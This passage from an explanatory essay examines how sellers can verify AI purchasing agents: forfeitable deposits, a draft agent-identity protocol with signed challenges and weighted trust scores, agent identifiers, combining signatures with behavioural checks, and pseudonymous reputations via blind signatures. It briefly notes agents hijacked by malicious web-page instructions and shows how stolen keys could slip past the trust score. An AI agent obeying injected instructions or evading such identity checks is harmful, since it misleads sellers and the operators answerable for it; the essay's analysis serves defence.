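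A seller can deter impostors by requiring a deposit that visitors forfeit if she rejects them and get back if she accepts them. If an impostor has a 2% chance of being accepted and $10,000 of credit is at stake, it expects to gain $200 per attempt and lose 98% of the deposit, so any deposit above about $204 makes trying unprofitable. If credit is capped at $1,000, a deposit of about $20 is enough. But if the seller wrongly rejects the real buyer 10% of the time, a $204 deposit costs that buyer an average of about $20 per visit. She also profits from each rejection, so buyers would probably want a neutral party to decide who forfeits. Friedman and Resnick note that an entry fee needs no such judge, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can exclude poorer honest players.

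### Signed credentials and trust scores

A cryptographic key would let the real buyer identify itself much more reliably. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) describes one way to do this. The draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body that has not adopted it.

Under the draft, the seller obtains a random challenge from an identity provider and asks the agent to sign it with a private key. She then checks that the signature is valid, the key is the one registered for this agent, no more than five minutes have passed, nobody has used the challenge before, and she trusts the provider. Checking the key against the registered one is essential because any impostor can produce a valid signature with its own key. Web Bot Auth applies the same idea to web traffic by having automated visitors sign their requests.

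A valid signature proves control of the key, but not whether the buyer, a thief or a second copy of the buyer is using it. The agent might also be following malicious instructions from a web page even though its key is safe.

The draft therefore adds a trust score between 0 and 1:

trust score = sum of (weight × factor score × confidence in the data)

Successful signature checks count for 25% of the score, and uptime, completed actions and security alerts for 15% each. Compliance and isolation from other software count for 10% each, age and history for 5%, consistency with past behaviour for 3%, and user ratings for 2%. A score of at least 0.90 makes an agent eligible for sensitive tasks such as financial access.

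These weights give little protection against a stolen key. If an agent with a perfect score suddenly behaved nothing like its past self, its score would fall only from 1 to 0.97. The draft also imposes a 5% penalty the first time a provider detects such a change, which would bring the score to about 0.92, still in the top category. The provider must also raise a security alert, which could lower the score further, and it may suspend the agent. Whether it does so probably matters more than the 3% weight.

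New agents may score too high because the draft drops any factor that has no data and shares its weight among the others. An agent with perfect signature checks and uptime but no other data would score 1.0, or 0.89 if the provider counted its lack of history as a zero. This gives operators a reason to replace a name that has a bad reputation with a new one, unless the provider restricts who can register.

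*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for particular instances, each consisting of a user and a history of interaction. An identifier would work like an aircraft's tail number, which links the aircraft to its maintenance and accident records. User accounts are too coarse for this because they only separate one user's AI systems from another's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an ID could also point to safety certifications. Hu and colleagues object that inspectors have to recertify a modified aircraft, whereas an operator can change an agent without anyone noticing. The identifier is still useful for finding out who was responsible for an accident, even if it is little help in predicting how the agent will behave.

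### When the signature and the behaviour disagree

Signatures and behaviour fail in different ways, so the seller can use both.

| | Behaviour matches the buyer's | Behaviour doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | Probably the buyer: give the usual credit up to the cap | Stolen key, hijacked agent or new model: hold the credit and ask the operator |
| No valid signature | Perhaps a mimic or an agent of the same design: treat as a newcomer | Treat as a newcomer |

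She should check the behaviour even when the signature is valid. Otherwise she would miss a stolen key, just as the honeypots missed agents that gave a plausible false name. She also should not accept matching behaviour in place of a signature.

A behavioural mismatch alone is weak evidence, as is a single failed LIDAR audit. If 1% of correctly signed visits come from thieves, and the behavioural test flags 70% of those and 10% of genuine visits, only about one flagged visit in fifteen comes from a thief. A flag therefore justifies delaying the credit and contacting the operator through an address already on file, but not cancelling the account.

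The operator can prevent some false alarms by announcing a change of model in advance. It should sign the announcement with a key that the agent can't use, so that someone who steals the agent's key can't forge one. After the announcement, the seller would collect new reference traces while keeping the credit cap low.

### The privacy cost of linking sessions

To recognise a returning agent, someone has to store its past sessions and connect them. Hu and colleagues argue that this differs from surveillance of people, because agents have no relevant privacy interests and monitors would check the agents' conduct rather than the content of people's interactions. But the agent's user does have such interests, and a record of the agent's conduct can reveal the user's occupation or union membership, as the studies of encrypted traffic and of agents' choices found. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*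 also warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

Friedman and Resnick propose a way to keep reputations without identifying anyone. Each person gets one permanent pseudonym for each "arena", such as a group of support forums. An operator could likewise have one name for furniture markets and another for medical services. A bad record in either arena would stay with the operator there, but nobody could connect the two names.

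The method uses a blind signature. The operator creates a new pair of keys, disguises the public one by multiplying it by a random number, and sends it to a certificate issuer with proof of the operator's real identity. The issuer checks that the operator doesn't already have a certificate for that market, then signs the disguised key. The operator then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a key the issuer has never seen. The operator should wait a random time before using the key, or the issuer could guess whose it is by watching for new names.

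In Friedman and Resnick's model, this restores almost full cooperation without making newcomers accept poor treatment until they build a reputation, because everyone distrusts ordinary names and honest players choose permanent ones. With companies, the issuer would also have to stop one owner from registering through several subsidiaries.

Behavioural recognition can undo this protection. If an operator's agents have the same unusual habits in both markets, an observer with traces from each could link the two names without breaking any cryptography. The operator could prevent this by using a different model and harness in each market, or by disguising the agents' habits, but then sellers would lose the behavioural evidence that might reveal a stolen key.
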